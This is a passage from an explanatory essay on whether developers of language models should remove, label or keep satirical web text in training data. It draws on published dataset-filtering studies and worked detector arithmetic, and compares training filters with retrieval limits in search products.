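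Better models should help, since the strongest ones can explain a whole satirical article very well. But a search product may use a smaller, cheaper model and give it only part of a page. To find out how often products repeat jokes as fact, researchers would need to test them on a large sample of ordinary users' questions, save the pages they fetch, and check how many false answers came from satire.

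## Whether to filter, label or keep humorous text

A developer worried that a model will repeat jokes as fact can remove humorous text from the training data, label it, or leave it in. The builders of open training sets publish their filtering rules, and none of those described below mentions satire. Whether a satirical article is kept depends on rules meant for spam, pornography, insults or poor writing.

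### Which jokes the rules remove

Deliberate removal mostly affects forums. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a blocklist that covers all of 5ch.net, a huge anonymous forum. Soldaini and colleagues excluded 26,123 Reddit forums from Dolma because Reddit had banned them or they contained a lot of sexual or otherwise explicit material. They also dropped comments with few votes, partly because such comments are more likely to start angry arguments. One of their rules does target a kind of joke, deleting repeated copies of "copypasta", text that users paste repeatedly for comic effect.

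*Olmo 3* filters Reddit more strictly, taking question-and-answer items only from forums on academically relevant subjects. This should exclude most joke forums from that source.

Other jokes disappear by accident. The original version of C4, an older web collection, left out every page containing even one word from a list of "bad" words, such as "sex". According to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), the list was originally meant to keep a search engine from suggesting offensive words as people typed. The rule must have removed many crude shitposts, along with serious pages about health, but it would have kept a politely worded hoax. It is still in use. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) reports applying it to part of that model's web text.

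Blocklists of websites can contain similar mistakes. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) used a list of about 4.6 million addresses, originally meant to help universities block content such as pornography and phishing. In a test on 832 million pages, the list matched 0.73%. The dataset's builders checked by hand every address with more than 4,000 matches and found pop-culture news sites and blogging platforms that didn't belong on the list. A small humor site listed by mistake would have had too few matches to be checked. *Olmo 3* draws on the same list, and its address filters removed 0.9% of the starting pages.

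### Quality classifiers

Many recent pipelines also use a quality classifier, a small program that scores each page by how closely it resembles examples of good text. For *Olmo 3*, these examples were mostly conversations with chatbots, plus answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. *Olmo 3* sorted web pages into 24 topics, discarded the lowest-scoring 40% of each topic and repeated the best pages up to seven times. A humorous page is therefore ranked against other entertainment pages rather than textbooks, although *Olmo 3* also gave far more weight to science and software than to most other topics.

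A quality classifier can give a good page a low score. *Olmo 3* follows the method of DCLM, an earlier dataset that used ordinary web pages as its examples of low quality. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) explains that this saved the cost of human labeling, but that many of those pages are well written. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found that such classifiers help by removing the worst text, and that they can give too much weight to irrelevant features such as length.

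Parody might score too well on filters for educational value. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) reports that rewriting a text in the style of Wikipedia can raise its score enough to get it past the filter. If parody benefits in the same way, these filters would drop sloppy shitposts and keep deadpan articles. The opposite would be better for preventing false beliefs, since models seem more inclined to learn claims written in a formal style. A parody with a very high score could even appear seven times in the training data.

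*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) has the best available figures on how these filters affect humor. The researchers sorted a cleaned web crawl into 24 topics and 24 formats, then measured how two quality filters changed the mixture. The filters were FineWeb-Edu, which rates educational value, and one from DCLM.

| Kind of page | Share of the crawl | After FineWeb-Edu filter | After DCLM filter |
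|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment (topic) | 8.1% | 1.6% | 8.8% |
| Politics (topic) | 7.9% | 8.5% | 12.4% |
| News articles (format) | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Comment sections and forums (format) | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Personal blogs (format) | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |

The filters kept only 29 billion of 200 billion tokens, so the losses are larger than the shares suggest. I calculate from these figures that about 3% of the entertainment text survived the FineWeb-Edu filter and 16% survived the DCLM filter.

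However, "entertainment" includes music, films, celebrities and nightlife as well as humor. Neither list has a separate category for satire. The definition of a news article requires journalists and a news organization, and "creative writing" covers stories, novels, poems and lyrics. An Onion article doesn't properly fit either definition. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) uses the same two lists, and *Olmo 3* uses only the topics. None of these projects reports how much satire its filters removed.

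Researchers could fairly easily measure how much satire the common filters remove. *AboutMe* (2024) used the pages on which websites describe themselves to find out whose writing those filters remove. A similar study could use these pages to find sites that call themselves satirical, then count how many of their articles remain after each filtering step.

### An experiment with toxic and low-quality text

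*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, by Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, reports an early experiment on how filtering affects a model. The researchers pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, varying the age, sources or filtering of the training text. One filter scored the quality of text by its resemblance to Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. Another used Perspective, a program that rates text for insults, threats and obscenity. They also tried inverse filters, which removed the text rated best or least toxic.

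They then fine-tuned each model on the test tasks, so that any systematic difference would come from pretraining. The table shows average question-answering results for models pretrained on parts of C4 and for a model pretrained on all of it.

| What the filter removed | Text kept | Change in question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-quality text, mild filter | 91% | +2.5% |
| Lowest-quality text, strict filter | 46% | +0.7% |
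| Highest-quality text | 73% | −3.1% |
| Most toxic text, mild filter | 95% | −0.7% |
| Most toxic text, strict filter | 61% | −2.7% |
| Least toxic text | 92% | +1.7% |

Removing low-quality text improved most of the models' scores, even when more than half the data was gone, though they did worse on questions about books. The models also got about 2% better at recognizing toxic language, but they produced more of it. Removing the highest-quality text also made them produce more, so the quality score alone can't explain the increase.

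Removing toxic text made the models less toxic, but also worse at recognizing toxicity and at answering questions unrelated to it. Some of the loss in question answering may come from training on less text. The loss in recognition is more relevant to satire because it remained after fine-tuning on labeled examples of toxic language. The models that recognized toxicity best were trained on data that had the text rated least toxic removed.

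By analogy, a model pretrained without satire might recognize it poorly, even if a developer later shows it some examples. The analogy is loose, because recognizing satire often depends on facts that a model can learn from serious text. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with satire.

### Removing satire

The argument for filtering is that a model can't learn a false claim in training if the claim isn't in the data. This matters most for plausible jokes about particular people, which a model might learn as fact even if they come with a warning. Satire is also a small part of the web, so a developer who could remove only satire would lose little text.

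Some data builders accept losing a lot of harmless text for this kind of safety. The builders of the Japanese corpus set their thresholds to catch as many harmful sites as possible, and say that their blocklist therefore includes "a lot of non-harmful websites". Others are less willing to lose text. *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett and Jones, 2024) describes a compromise between safety and the amount of text left to train on. For Dolma, Soldaini and colleagues tested a strict toxicity filter that removed about 30% of the text and a loose one that removed about 6%. The strict filter generally produced better models, but they chose the loose one because they needed the tokens.

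One objection to filtering is that it removes the examples from which a model learns to recognize and write jokes. I think a more serious objection is that the easiest satire to remove does the least harm. A blocklist can exclude The Onion, but not every site that has copied an Onion article without crediting it.

Suppose a story appears 20 times in a crawl, five times on the satirical site and 15 times as reposts with no cues that it is a joke. Blocking the site removes a quarter of the copies, including all those with such cues. In the mixture formula, this lowers the weight on joke text but leaves the false answer in the text that looks serious. News reports that debunk the joke, if there are any, would help.

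The same thing can happen when writers opt out. Websites can specify what crawlers may collect in a file called robots.txt. The Lucie developers left out sites that used this file to refuse Common Crawl's crawler, and sites that had no such file. This respects satirists who don't want their work in training data, but it has no effect on copies elsewhere. Some forum users, such as the members of r/poisonai, want their jokes to end up in training data. Blocking that forum would not have removed the false article that DuckDuckGo cited in the rabies case.

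### What a detector would throw away

A developer could try to catch the reposts with a program that detects satire from the text alone. The trouble is that satire is rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a crawl has a million pages and 0.5% of them are satirical. That makes 5,000 satirical pages and 995,000 serious ones. The detector catches 80% of the satire and wrongly flags 30% of the serious pages. (GPT-5 mini did about as badly on serious Romanian sentences, though whole articles should be easier.)

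The detector removes 5,000 × 0.8 = 4,000 satirical pages and 995,000 × 0.3 = 298,500 serious ones. The developer therefore loses about 75 serious pages for each satirical page removed. The table shows how much it would help if the detector removed fewer serious pages while still catching 80% of the satire.

| False positive rate | Satirical pages removed | Serious pages removed | Satire among removed pages |
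|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4,000 | 298,500 | 1.3% |
| 5% | 4,000 | 49,750 | 7.4% |
| 1% | 4,000 | 9,950 | 29% |
| 0.4% | 4,000 | 3,980 | 50% |

Even a detector that correctly classifies 99% of serious pages would discard more than twice as much serious text as satire. Detectors tend to mistake strange or informal writing for humor, so the serious pages they discard might include many opinion columns, personal blogs and reports of odd but true events.

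Searching where satire is common helps a great deal. If a developer first picks out 1,000 pages, half of them satirical, the same poor detector flags 400 satirical pages and 150 serious ones. Developers can find such pages by using a list of known humor sites or by looking for near-copies of articles from those sites. *Olmo 3*'s developers already match near-identical pages across the web to delete duplicates, and the same matching could trace many reposts back to The Onion, though it would miss retellings.

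### Labeling satire

Labels would let a developer keep the examples and restore the missing cue that they are humorous. A wrong label does less damage than a wrong deletion, because the text remains in the data. With a good detector and a model that uses the labels, labeling would be better than filtering in almost every way.

Both conditions are hard to meet. If the detector with the 30% false positive rate labeled pages instead of deleting them, 98.7% of the pages it labeled "satire" would be serious. The model would be unlikely to learn that the label signals falsehood, and if it did, it might also learn to treat a large part of the web as unreliable. Labels based on the site's name avoid this problem, and in training experiments detailed source labels worked better than coarse ones. But they don't help with reposts unless someone first traces each repost to its original site.

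It isn't obvious whether to label whole articles or single paragraphs. Smădu and colleagues cite research from 2017 which found that satirical cues are spread unevenly through an article and that a single paragraph can be more informative than the whole. A label on the whole article also covers its true statements. Labeling paragraphs would be more precise, but detectors are weaker on shorter text.

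Labels may also not work as intended. In the experiments described earlier, labels controlled style, but warnings in fine-tuning mostly failed to stop models from treating plausible claims as true. Labels might work better in pretraining, but I would want to see tests on real satire before relying on them.

### Keeping satire

The default is to keep any text that passes the other filters and rely on the model to learn to tell humorous text from serious text. This approach has some support. Next-word prediction rewards a model for distinguishing kinds of text, and in one experiment small models learned to separate true passages from false ones only if their training data contained some false ones. Li and colleagues found that adding 4chan posts to pretraining made toxic language easier to suppress later. However, training on popular tweets harmed models that had already been trained as assistants.

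*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* also found that models usually did best when trained on all or nearly all of the available sources, and it recommends including even sources that seem to have little to do with the intended tasks. But removing social text, about 1% of the data, slightly improved average question answering, by 0.4%. This gives no strong reason to think that forum posts are essential for general ability. The tests didn't measure whether they help models understand jokes.

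Keeping satire in training data relies on the cues that mark it as satire, which current pipelines don't reliably preserve. An article kept without its cues still contains the false claim but lacks much of what makes it harmless. The easiest improvement may be to leave the site's name and any "satire" tag in the text. This needs no detector, although it doesn't help with copies that have already lost both.

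Later training can make an assistant answer in a serious voice, which removes most of the risk from jokes the model has learned as jokes. It helps much less when the model has learned a joke from serious-looking text, as in the repost example. Developers can directly correct famous errors they know about, but they may never hear of an old hoax about an obscure person.

### Limits on training and limits on retrieval

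Removing satire from a model's training data doesn't stop a search product that uses the model from fetching satirical pages. It might make the product worse if the model becomes less able to recognize the jokes in those pages. Google limited satire in AI Overviews without changing the model's training. A company can both filter training data and limit what its search product uses, but it should judge the two measures separately.

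A company can quickly undo a mistaken retrieval limit, but correcting a mistaken training filter requires training the model again. A retrieval limit can also allow satire for some questions and exclude it for others. If a user asks what The Onion wrote about eating rocks, the system should retrieve the article, but it shouldn't use the article to answer someone who asks how many rocks to eat. A pretraining filter can't make that distinction because it runs before users ask their questions.

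Detection is also easier at this stage. The product can use the live page, including its name, layout and disclaimer, before extraction removes anything. Satire is also no longer rare in a data void. Suppose that 80 of the 100 pages a product fetches for questions like the one about rocks are jokes. The detector that was so wasteful on the whole crawl would flag 64 jokes and only six serious pages, so 91% of its warnings would be right. It would still miss 16 jokes, some of which might be the reposts that look most respectable.
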